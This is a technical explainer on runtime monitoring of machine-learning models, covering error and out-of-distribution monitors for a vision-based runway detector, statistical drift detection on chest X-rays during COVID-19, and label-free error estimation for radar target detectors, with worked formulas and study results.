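How well a monitor appears to work can depend on how it is scored. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, in 53 runs with various faults added to the camera image. The monitor checked the image's contrast and whether boxes appeared too suddenly. It scored well frame by frame, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then scored it by collisions and time spent driving. Accidents occurred in 15% of the runs without the monitor, and it prevented only half of them, with an availability cost of 0.80. A single false alarm stopped the car and ended the run, so all the remaining frames were lost.

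They also tested a monitor for drones that must make an emergency landing in a city. It caught 80% of the hazard when they scored each proposed landing spot separately. When they scored the spot the drone finally chose, the safety gain was only 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212. Rejecting a safe spot can also be dangerous, because there may not be another.

Dario and colleagues do not model what the aircraft does after the monitors reject an image. It could continue on other instruments for a few seconds, or abandon the approach and try again. If each image independently had a 40.8% chance of rejection, the chance of ten accepted images in a row would be about 0.5%. In practice the rejections would cluster, so some approaches would go undisturbed and others would lose camera guidance for long stretches. The team considers the availability too low for safety-critical systems.

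### Noise, fog and blur

In a second experiment, the team applied five kinds of corruption to the test images: excess brightness, defocus, fog, Gaussian noise (random speckle) and a blur like that of frosted glass. They applied each at three strengths. The corruption did not change the recorded position and attitude, so the ODD monitor could not detect it. The table shows some of the OOD monitor's results, again per 1,000 images.

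| Corruption | Wrong without monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 319 | 319 | 0 | 679 of 681 |
| Severe noise | 816 | 816 | 0 | 184 of 184 |
| Dense fog | 293 | 281 | 12 | 666 of 707 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 327 | 134 of 614 |

With mild noise the residual hazard is zero, but the monitor achieves this by rejecting 998 of the 1,000 images. Any monitor can reach zero by rejecting everything, but then the landing system never gives an answer. The detector is still right on 68% of the images with mild noise, so the system loses almost all of its correct answers.

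A lower availability cost also doesn't always mean a better monitor, because the cost cannot exceed the share of images that the detector gets right. It falls from 0.679 with mild noise to 0.184 with severe noise, even though the monitor rejects every image with severe noise. The cost is lower only because the detector gets fewer of those images right, which leaves fewer correct results for the monitor to reject.

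By contrast, medium frosted blur nearly doubles the detector's error rate, yet the monitor rejects only 194 images and catches 60 errors. Rejecting 194 images at random would catch about 75. The monitor directly measures edges, which speckle creates all over an image, but this blur probably leaves all four numbers within their usual ranges.

The OMS monitor did badly on corrupted images. With medium noise, it caught 37 of 600 errors and rejected 146 correct results, which is much worse than random. Dario and colleagues think this happens because the monitor depends on the detector's own processing, which the corruption disturbs. They therefore recommend filtering out corrupted images before the detector runs. Another likely reason is that the monitor examines the logits of the boxes the detector draws, so it has nothing to examine if noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box.

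### Is an unusual image a wrong answer?

Guérin and colleagues give several reasons why detecting unusual, or out-of-distribution, inputs is a poor substitute for detecting wrong answers. One is that "unusual" has no clear boundary. They brightened small photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. To call some of these images out-of-distribution, one has to choose the step at which that begins. One could define a set of images as out-of-distribution once accuracy on it falls below some limit. That definition may suit drift tests on batches, but it cannot be used to classify a single image.

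Even with a clear boundary, an OOD detector would reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. Replacing the network with another one trained on the same data would also change which images are misclassified without changing which images are unusual. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, uses the same error-based definition and points out that the training data often contains images that the model misclassifies.

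Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to test how well detecting unusual images catches a network's errors. They mixed ordinary test images with images from 27 unusual sets and used their knowledge of each image's source to reject exactly the unusual ones. When the unusual images showed objects the network had never learned, every answer on them was bound to be wrong, but the detector still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors because those errors were on ordinary images. With blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. The researchers then compared six real monitors and found that their ranking for detecting unusual images differed from their ranking for detecting errors. A good score on the usual OOD benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will catch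 errors.

Dario and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, nevertheless keep an OOD monitor as a precaution. The training data may not cover OOD inputs, which can make the model more fragile on them, so the monitor rejects them without waiting for evidence of an error. The team accepts the large loss of availability because it considers such corruptions rare in practice.

The case for rejecting images as a precaution is strongest for fog, because the system's stated conditions require clear weather and no monitor in the experiment except the OOD monitor checks for it. But the claim that abnormal images are rare doesn't explain the results on uncorrupted images, where the OOD monitor rejected 191 in 1,000, most of them correctly processed. If it cuts off 1% at each end of four distributions, it should reject at most 8% of images that resemble the training data. It seems to treat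 many ordinary views of new runways as abnormal, perhaps because it learned what is normal from only 22 runways.

### Other checks on the output

Dario and colleagues' detector already discards boxes with a confidence score below 0.695, so the 202 errors remain even after a confidence check. Ferreira and colleagues report that score-based monitors have detected unfamiliar inputs well but seem to be worse at detecting actual errors.

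Some variants use information that the softmax function removes. Two classes with raw scores of 2 and 0 get probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two classes with raw scores of 10 and 8. The energy score is based on log Σ exp(z_i), where z_i are the raw scores. This is about 2.1 for the first pair and 10.1 for the second, so the energy score can distinguish a weak response from a strong one. These methods were mostly designed for classifiers, which choose between categories, rather than for detectors.

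A model can also learn to estimate the error in its own output. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to give a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of each runway corner. They warn that these values are reliable only on the kind of data the model handles well, so they added a geometric check adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers look for a faulty satellite by testing whether all the signals agree.

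Four corners give eight coordinates, but the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. The program finds the position and attitude that best fit the corners, projects the known runway shape back into the image, and adds up the squared mismatches, each divided by σ². If the σ values are right, this sum exceeds c with probability e^(−c/2), so a threshold of 13.8 would reject about one good image in 1,000. The check can expose a single misplaced corner, but not four corners that are wrong in a consistent way, for example because the model has detected the parallel runway next to the right one.

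Feature distances compare the network's internal numbers with those it produced for the training images. The box monitor is a crude version of this. The Mahalanobis distance also takes into account how the numbers vary together:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here h is the new list of numbers, μ the training average and Σ the covariance matrix. Suppose two numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Then D² is about 4 for the point (2, 2) and 80 for (2, −2). A box with limits of −2.5 and 2.5 on each number would accept both points. But one average and one covariance matrix describe the training data well only if the data form a single compact cloud. Either distance measures how unfamiliar the network's response is, which is more closely related to error than image brightness is, but is not the same as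 error.

Conformal prediction works differently, because it enlarges the answer instead of rejecting it. Zouzou and colleagues took images with known runways and measured how far each side of the predicted box would have to move outwards to enclose the true one. From n such measurements per side, they took the value at rank (1 − α/4)(n + 1), rounded up, and moved that side of every new box outwards by that amount. The result is a guarantee:

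P(the enlarged box contains the whole runway) ≥ 1 − α

The division by 4 splits the permitted failure rate α among the four sides. With α at 0.3, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, above the 70% target, and the average margin was 7 to 12 pixels. The original boxes overlapped well with the true ones but almost never contained the whole runway. The two detectors' scores on a scale from 0 to 100 that requires complete containment rose from about 1 to between 53 and 57.

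A failure rate of 30% is far too high for aviation, and a lower one needs more data. The rank in the formula exists only if n is at least 4/α − 1, so a failure rate of one in a million would need about four million labelled images. The guarantee is an average over all images and does not identify those on which the prediction fails. It holds only if the images seen in operation come from the same distribution as those used to set the margins, so fog or a new camera can invalidate it. It does not cover a runway for which the detector draws no box.

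A monitor can check whether the detected box changes consistently over time, without assuming anything about confidence scores or training data. The width of a runway in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so it should triple between 3 nautical miles and 1. A box that shrinks or jumps sideways during a steady approach is probably wrong. Ferreira and colleagues also describe monitors that learn from data what size of box to expect at each position in the image. However, a check over time misses steady errors, such as mistaking a taxiway for the runway in every image, because the box still grows at a plausible rate. Dario and colleagues tested their images one at a time, so their results do not show how much a check over time would add.

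### Monitoring what the network has recognised

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) look inside the network for features that people can recognise. They do this partly because draft guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, calls for monitoring a model's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs.

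Their network finds the four runway corners. It divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with a vector of 384 numbers. A single number in the vector seldom has a clear meaning, so the researchers used an algorithm called K-SVD to find 512 recurring directions, or "atoms". Each patch's vector is approximately a combination of eight atoms. Some atoms respond to runway edges or threshold markings, and others to the colours or textures of a particular simulator.

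The researchers used a statistic to separate the two kinds of atom. They measured how often each atom was active in images from four sources, a flight simulator and three collections of satellite imagery, then divided the standard deviation of the four rates by their mean. They labelled the half of the atoms with the lowest ratios "content" and the rest "style". Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total weight in the part of the network that calculates the corner positions. That share does not predict accuracy, though. A second network, trained from scratch, had a share of 80% but a typical error of 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. For a runway seen from several kilometres away, an error of more than two pixels can put the calculated position off by hundreds of metres.

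The runtime monitor checks which atoms are active in an image. With a_j = 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, it calculates

P(enough runway features present) = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j)

where σ here is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive. Without active atoms the monitor therefore leans towards rejection, and each atom it uses can only make acceptance more likely. A penalty on the size of the β_j removed most atoms and left 34 of the 512, of which 78% were content atoms. An engineer can read from the result which expected features were missing.

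The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning it scored a randomly chosen good image above a randomly chosen bad one 96% of the time. But the bad images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so the network could not have located them. Valentin and colleagues call such inputs out-of-model-scope because the necessary features are absent, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The experiment shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in the crop. It did not test whether the monitor can detect when the network misplaces the corners of a visible runway by ten pixels, an error that may leave all the expected atoms active.

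The labels "content" and "style" can also mislead. The researchers split the atoms at the median, so half of them would count as content in any network, however badly it had learned the task. And if all four image sources share an incidental feature, such as clear skies, an atom that responds to it will be equally active in all of them and be labelled content.

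## Chest X-ray models and the arrival of COVID-19: testing whether inputs have drifted

The runway monitors judge one image at a time. A hospital can also check whether its X-rays have changed as a group by comparing this month's with those from an earlier period, which doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to chest X-rays from before and during the first wave of COVID-19. The model's average performance hardly changed when the disease arrived, but a statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected that the data had changed.

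### The hospital and its X-rays

The data are 239,235 frontal chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system with three sites in Mississauga, Ontario. The model is a neural network that scores each image for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The team started from a version trained on another hospital's images and trained it further on 10,000 Trillium X-rays from early 2016. For ground truth, they used software that extracts findings from the radiologists' reports.

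COVID-19 changed the X-rays in two ways from March 2020. Hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became frequent, and fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses. To look for this natural drift, the team repeatedly compared 500 images from a 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving a 30-day gap between the two periods. They extended any period that had too few images.

They also created synthetic drifts. They drew a reference set of 4,000 images and a second, random set of the same size, then replaced 5% to 50% of the second set with images of patients from one group, such as men, people over 65 or patients at one hospital site. They repeated each comparison ten times.

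### Four ways to compare two sets of cases

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares a single number, such as age, between two sets of cases. Let F_ref(z) be the share of reference cases with a value of z or less, and F_new(z) the same share among new cases. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

If 45% of the reference patients and 60% of the new patients are 60 or younger, D is at least 0.15. Chance alone produces some gap, so the test signals drift only when D exceeds a threshold. With n cases in each window and a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for 100 cases per window and 0.019 for 10,000.

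If ages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 years, D reaches 0.19 when the average age changes by about nine years, and 0.019 when it changes by about ten months. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average age in the chest X-ray data at Massachusetts General Hospital fell from 59.5 in late 2019 to 58.6 over the next 18 months. With 10,000 cases per window, that drop of about 11 months is enough for an alarm, although it is very unlikely to harm a model by itself. A clinic with only 100 cases per window could easily miss a change of five years.

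The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change instead of its statistical significance. Banks use it to check whether current borrowers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. It sorts cases into categories and compares each category's reference share p_j with its new share q_j:

PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) ln(q_j / p_j)

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a PSI between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. At Massachusetts General, the share of X-rays taken from front to back rose from under 20% to over 40% by mid-2020. A rise from 20% to 40% gives a PSI of 0.2 × ln 2 + (−0.2) × ln 0.75, or about 0.20. The change probably mattered, because the heart looks larger in these images and the model got worse at recognising enlarged hearts at about the same time.

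The fixed thresholds do not adjust for the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI of n cases in B categories averages roughly (B − 1)/n, which is 0.18 for 50 cases in ten categories. In simulations in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023), 24% of such samples exceeded the 0.25 threshold without any drift. With 500 cases and a true index of 0.10, only 0.03% of samples exceeded it. Potgieter and colleagues regard this as a failure to detect a moderate shift, but since 0.10 is well below the threshold, it is a failure only if a shift of that size matters.

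In large datasets, the PSI has an advantage over significance tests such as the chi-squared test. The chi-squared test adds up (O − E)²/E over all categories, where O is the observed count and E is the count expected if nothing has changed. In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared US cancer-registry data from different years. Most of the chi-squared tests were significant, even though the differences were tiny (0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1).

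An image has too many pixels to test one by one. Kore and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress each X-ray into 512 numbers, which they compared all at once using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function called a kernel gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, for example k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), where σ sets the scale. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the old set) + (average within the new set) − 2 × (average between the sets)

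If images have an average similarity of 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between the sets, MMD² is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain that value, the program mixes the two sets, splits them at random and recalculates MMD², many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the observed one. A p-value below 0.05 usually triggers the alarm.

The hospital can also run the test on the model's outputs, which are 14 scores per X-ray. In *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tested this method on small photographs and handwritten digits that they had altered with noise, rotations and other changes. With 500 new images, KS tests on the model's scores detected 65% of the shifts, compared with 47% for KS tests on the raw pixels. But the scores leave out most of the information in an image, so two quite different sets of X-rays can produce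 the same distribution of scores.

### What the detectors found

Kore and colleagues applied MMD to the image features, the model's outputs, and both together. The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. Meanwhile, the model's average AUROC across findings stayed roughly level (AUROC is the chance that the model scores an X-ray with a finding higher than one without it).

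In the synthetic drifts, the combined test did not detect even the largest increase in the proportion of men when each set had 500 images. With 4,000 images, it detected the increase only when the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample with men. If half the patients were originally men, that means an increase from 50% to 70%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 with only 500 images, so the pandemic must have changed the X-rays far more than these increases in the proportion of men did.

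The combined test's sensitivity also depended on which group of patients increased. It detected the change when 5% of patients were replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% for patients over 65. Part of the reason may be that young adults were 6% of patients and over-65s were 62%, so many of the patients replaced with over-65s were already over 65 themselves. The 5% replacement raises the share of young adults by about 5 percentage points, and the 30% replacement raises the share of over-65s by about 11. But a group's original share cannot be the whole explanation, because the test detected an increase in inpatients, the most common type of patient, more easily than an increase in outpatients. The researchers do not know why, and warn that a detector could protect some groups of patients better than others.

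### Why performance can stay level

A change in the inputs may be irrelevant to the model's task, or it may make the model better at detecting some findings and worse at detecting others. At Massachusetts General, the model got worse at detecting enlarged hearts during the pandemic but better at detecting lung opacity, and an average over findings hides some of this. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the aggregate scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings changed more but were noisy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) similarly warns that averages over patients can mask a decline in one subgroup.

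AUROC also cannot detect pure label shift, because a pneumonia case has the same chance of scoring above a healthy one no matter how common pneumonia becomes. The shift can still worsen the model's calibration.

Drift can also distort measurements of a model's performance. Suppose a model errs on 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital audits 90 men and 10 women each month to match its past mix of patients. The audit gives an error rate of about 9%. If the patient mix reverses, the real error rate rises to about 19%, but the audit still gives about 9%. Kore and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that hospitals should track their inputs even when they have labels. Labels that software extracts from reports may also become less accurate when the patients or the reports change.

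### Many features and many days

A monitor that tests 14 features separately, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm if the features are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, which gives 0.36% per feature and keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. It also makes each test less sensitive, because with 100 cases per window it raises the KS threshold from 0.19 to about 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that separate KS tests with this correction detected shifts about as well as MMD did on all the features together.

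The correction covers only one day's tests, so a hospital that repeats them daily at 5% can still expect false alarms on about 18 days a year. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. With a PSI threshold of 0.2 and 100 cases a day, the monitor raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it raised an alarm on 1 or 2 days, and with 300, on none. False alarms in small batches were much more frequent than one would expect from Potgieter and colleagues' simulations, perhaps because some census features have rare categories that are often empty in a small batch.

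### Windows and baselines

A longer window contains more cases, which reduces random variation, but it also mixes more old data with the new. Merkow and colleagues used 30-day windows that moved forward a day at a time. On the tenth day after a sudden change, about two-thirds of the images in such a window still predate the change. They also tried 15 and 45 days, and the longer windows gave a steadier signal but detected changes later. Overlapping windows also make alarms last longer, because an unusual week stays in the window for a month.

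The choice of reference period matters as much. Kore and colleagues moved theirs forward with the new data. This detects abrupt changes, but the alarm stops once both periods contain the new kind of data, and a slow drift may never trigger it because each month resembles the one before last. A fixed reference can reveal slow drift, but if it contains only summer patients, it may also trigger an alarm every winter. Comparing January with the previous January avoids that if the hospital has a year of data and the previous January was normal. The data from January 2020 came from before the pandemic, so comparing January 2021 with them would have mixed the effects of season and COVID-19 in a different way.

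Merkow and colleagues reset their reference by replacing the data from late 2019 with data from late 2020, and the drift score returned to its normal range. Resetting makes the monitor useful again for detecting further changes, but it doesn't make the model more accurate. They recommend auditing the model before resetting the reference, because otherwise the hospital may adopt a period of poor performance as its new standard.

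### Combining images, metadata and outputs

Kore and colleagues' detectors used the images and the model's scores to detect a change in the proportion of men among the patients, but the hospital already had each patient's sex on record. If the number of men rises from 100 in one sample of 200 patients to 140 in the next 200, the chi-squared statistic is 16.7, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A test on the records can therefore detect such a change with a few hundred patients, while the image test needed thousands.

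Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, combine such records with two other sources. Their monitor checks the metadata stored with each X-ray, such as age, sex, viewing angle and scanner settings. It also checks the image features from an autoencoder and the model's scores. It uses KS statistics for numbers and chi-squared statistics for categories, then turns them into one score:

MMC = Σ α_i (m_i − ζ_i) / η_i

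Here m_i is the statistic for feature i, and ζ_i and η_i are its average and standard deviation in normal data. The weight α_i is the strength of the correlation between the statistic and the model's AUROC on older, labelled data. Once engineers have set the weights, the monitor needs no further labels. In this first version, a lower score means more drift.

Because test statistics depend on the number of cases, the program draws 2,500 cases with replacement from each 30-day window, calculates the statistics, and averages them over 20 such draws. This puts all windows on the same scale, but it can't add information to a small window, which may contain as few as 150 X-rays.

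The researchers tested the monitor on 11,509 images from a Spanish hospital. When they added side views, which the model had not learned to read, the model's AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the monitor's score fell to about −4. With side views only, the AUROC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. In another test, children's X-rays lowered the score much more than the AUROC. In a third test, the researchers substituted images that were difficult for the model, and the weighted score fell along with the AUROC, whereas an unweighted average barely differed between the image streams. This third test is weaker evidence for the weighting than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had also used difficult images, selected by a similar method, to set the weights.

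MMC+, a monitor by Merkow and colleagues, succeeds CheXstray. It measures distances between distributions instead of using test statistics, shows a margin of uncertainty, and takes its image features from a general medical-imaging model. A higher score now means more drift. MMC+ corrects for chance by subtracting the typical distance between two random reference samples of the same size.

The team tested it on 90,581 X-ray studies from Massachusetts General. They set the alarm threshold at 10 using Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance that any quantity lies at least T standard deviations above its average to 1/(1 + T²), or about 1% for T = 10. The score stayed below 10 before the pandemic, then rose and crossed the threshold about four weeks after Massachusetts declared an emergency on 10 March 2020. The delay was due partly to the long window and partly to the cautious threshold,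 since for a bell curve 2.3 standard deviations would give the same 1%.

When the score was below 10, the AUROC for enlarged hearts was within its normal range in 71% of windows. When the score was above 10, that share fell to 5%. For fluid in the lungs (edema), the figures were 85% and 81%, so the same drift barely affected the model's performance on that finding. This is the best evidence here that input drift can accompany a real loss of performance. But it comes from one hospital and essentially one event, and any quantity that changed in March 2020 would show a similar relation. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which has applied for a patent covering parts of the method.

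### Detectors for continuous streams

The tests so far compare two batches. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, instead updates a running total with each new measurement:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the new measurement, in standard deviations above its normal average, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The total starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. A second total tracks decreases in the same way. The max keeps the total from becoming negative over a long quiet period and hiding a later rise.

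Suppose x_t is the daily share of X-rays that the model marks as pneumonia, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. If the share rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the total grows by 0.5 a day on average, and the alarm comes after about ten days. If there is no drift and the daily values are independent and normally distributed, a false alarm occurs about once in 940 days. A simple daily limit with the same false-alarm rate would take about 52 days to detect the same change, because it tests each day's share separately and doesn't add up the small daily excesses.

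*KAISEN* (2026) reports tests of a CUSUM on simulated clinical data. At one setting, the CUSUM detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts after an average of about 3,000 patients and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three simulated cohorts, and seven of the eight misses came from another, so the same alarm limit did not suit every cohort. In a smaller test, raising the limit eliminated the false alarms but lengthened the average detection delay from 1.25 windows to 5.25.

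ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses the length of its window automatically. It keeps recent measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and tries many ways of cutting them into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a limit ε, it raises an alarm and discards the oldest data. For parts of n₀ and n₁ measurements, a standard form of the limit is

ε = √( (1/2)(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ) )

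where n = n₀ + n₁ and δ sets the permitted false-alarm rate. The n inside the logarithm allows for the many cuts. With 800 older and 200 newer X-rays and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.19. A jump in positive results from 10% to 30% would therefore trigger the alarm, but one from 10% to 20% would not. With 2,000 in each part, ε falls to about 0.08. The window grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose between 15 and 45 days. But once ADWIN has discarded the old data, it no longer compares new patients with those on whom the hospital validated the model.

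### A simulation at two NHS trusts

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service. "Federated" means each trust processes its X-rays locally and shares only summary results. The team ran 898 old X-rays at one site and 564 at the other through two commercial models to simulate live use. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average. Some of the researchers are from Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

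FAMOS monitors the models' outputs with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) that adjusts for each patient's age and sex. A regression on early cases gives the probability p that the model will report a finding in a patient of that age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, each positive result adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the total and each negative one adds ln(1/(1 + p)). With p = 0.1, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall when there is no drift and to rise if the odds double. The team simulated 5,000 sequences without drift for each finding and chose a limit that about 5% of them would cross.

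Most findings stayed within their limits, but four produced signals. One model began to report a type of lung opacity more often and two features of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. Neither supplier had updated its model. Some of the signals may be due to chance, because the team ran separate tests for each finding, model and direction without a Bonferroni correction. Eighty such tests would produce four false signals on average.

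The input check flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual. Most had real problems, such as poor positioning. But the method sets its threshold near the 90th percentile of the data, so it will flag somewhat under 10% of almost any collection. The number of flagged images is therefore not evidence of drift. These results cover only one site because the platform deleted the other site's raw data after 30 days, before the team had extracted them.

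FAMOS also monitored the people who used the models. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays over three months and accepted or rejected the models' results. The readers' agreement with the models didn't change at one site, but at the other the fitted agreement rate rose from about 70% to 83%, although no reader crossed a CUSUM limit. Without ground truth, the researchers could not tell whether these readers had learned when to trust the models or had stopped checking the results carefully.

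The study shows that the platform can run in a hospital's computer system, but the team added no known drift to the X-rays, so the results do not show how well FAMOS detects drift.

### Alarms about inputs or alarms about harm

In the joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies say that hospitals should monitor AI models for drifts in accuracy. This requires labels, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) concludes that label-based methods therefore suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring. Kore and colleagues propose tracking inputs continuously and collecting labels only after a drift alarm. The decline in recognising enlarged hearts at Massachusetts General supports this approach, since a check on the viewing angle could have prompted an audit without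 new labels.

The objection is that many such alarms concern harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues divided photographs of objects into two sets by camera angle. Their tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on both sets. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in 2023 a monitor at Clalit Health Services in Israel detected a shift in a blood-test value used by a live model that predicts hospital admissions, but the value had little influence on the predictions. At Massachusetts General, monitors based on p-values repeatedly raised alarms when nothing substantial had changed.

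Singh warns that engineers who receive too many alarms begin to ignore them or switch them off. The simulation counts alarms but does not measure how people respond to them. Better thresholds would remove many of the false alarms, but not alarms about real changes that do no harm. To avoid those, a monitor needs some information about the model's errors. Researchers have developed methods that raise an alarm only on harmful drift, and sequential tests that use labels as they arrive.

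A hospital can also label a few well-chosen cases after an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, picked the images it most confidently identified as new, and checked the original model's answers on those. They got a good approximation of the model's accuracy on the new data by labelling only 0.1% to 1% of the images. For 10,000 X-rays, a radiologist would need to read 10 to 100, although Rabanser and colleagues did not test the method on medical images.

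## A radar detector in changing clutter: estimating accuracy without labels

A drift test can detect a change in a model's inputs even when its error rate stays the same. Label-free performance estimation methods estimate the error rate itself. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, tested one such method on neural networks that detect ships and buoys in coastal radar echoes. When the networks only had to tell targets from sea, the estimated error rate was off by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 27 for the best older method. The new method relies on the strong assumption that targets are as common in use as they were in the training data.

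### Echoes without labels

A radar sends out pulses and sorts the returning echoes by distance into range cells. For each cell, the detector has to choose between two explanations of the signal x:

- no target: x = c + n
- target: x = s + c + n

Here s is the target's echo, n is electronic noise and c is clutter, the echoes from everything else, mostly waves at sea. A rough sea returns stronger and more erratic echoes. Some resemble a buoy's echo and cause false alarms, and others mask a weak target. A network trained on data from one calm afternoon may therefore make many more errors when the wind rises, even though the radar and the network have not changed.

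Nobody can quickly check the detector's answers, because a boat may appear at any time and on any course, and labelling the echoes takes manual inspection, comparison with other sources or analysis after the event. Zang and colleagues want to retrain the network only when the estimated error rate has clearly risen, because needless updates cost money and can add errors if the network learns from its own wrong answers.

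### Matching outputs to the expected share of targets

For each cell, the network outputs a probability for every class. The simplest estimate, average confidence, treats the highest of these as the chance that the answer is right. Over N cells, the estimated error rate is

E = (1/N) Σ (1 − highest probability for cell i)

This fails when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose that in rough water the network gives nine out of ten cells a 95% probability of containing a target and the tenth a 5% probability. It is 95% confident about every cell, so the estimated error rate is 5%. But if half the cells contain targets, as in the training data, at least four of the nine reported targets are false, and the true error rate across the ten cells is at least 40%.

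Zang and colleagues' method, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), makes use of that mismatch:

1. Collect the network's outputs for N new cells.
2. Write down N labels in the same proportions as in the labelled validation data. In the example, that means five "target" labels and five "clutter" labels.
3. Work out the cost of pairing each output with each label. With two classes, the cost is one minus the probability that the network gave to that label, so pairing a 95% target with "target" costs 0.05 and pairing it with "clutter" costs 0.95.
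4. Find the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. The average cost is the estimated error rate.

In the example, POT matches five of the nine reported targets to the "target" labels, adding 0.05 each to the total. It has to match the other four to "clutter" labels, adding 0.95 each, and it matches the tenth cell to the last "clutter" label, adding 0.05. The estimated error is (5 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.95 + 0.05)/10, or 41%. POT never estimates a lower error than average confidence does, because average confidence matches every output to whichever label adds least.

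A second version, TPOT, counts the high-cost pairs instead of averaging the costs, so a few extreme outputs cannot dominate the estimate. It uses the validation data to choose a threshold t such that the share of pairs with a cost of at least t equals the network's known error rate. It then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of pairs with a cost of at least t. In the example, any t between 0.05 and 0.95 gives an estimate of 40%.

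Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) already published this calculation under another name, in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, and tested it on eleven image and text datasets. With two classes, sorting the outputs finds the best pairs. With more classes, computing time grows with the cube of the number of cells, but *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023) reports that batches of 2,000 are enough.

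### Three days off Yantai

The echoes come from a public dataset that a radar at Yantai, in eastern China, recorded from 12 to 15 November 2022. The radar observed two steel buoys and passing cargo ships while the sea state ranged from 2 (waves up to half a metre) to 5 (2.5 to 4 metres). The dataset has 71 recordings of 65.5 seconds each, made hourly. It also contains echoes of a simulated target, added to increase variety.

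The team trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, with two recordings for each sea state. They then ran each detector on the other 70 recordings, which gave 560 comparisons of estimated and true error rates. To prevent many easy recordings from hiding a few bad ones, they grouped the comparisons by true error rate and gave every group equal weight. The table shows the resulting average error of each estimate, in percentage points.

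| Method | How it estimates the error rate | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | One minus the average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Importance weighting | Reweights old errors to match the new confidence scores | 32.0 | 36.0 |
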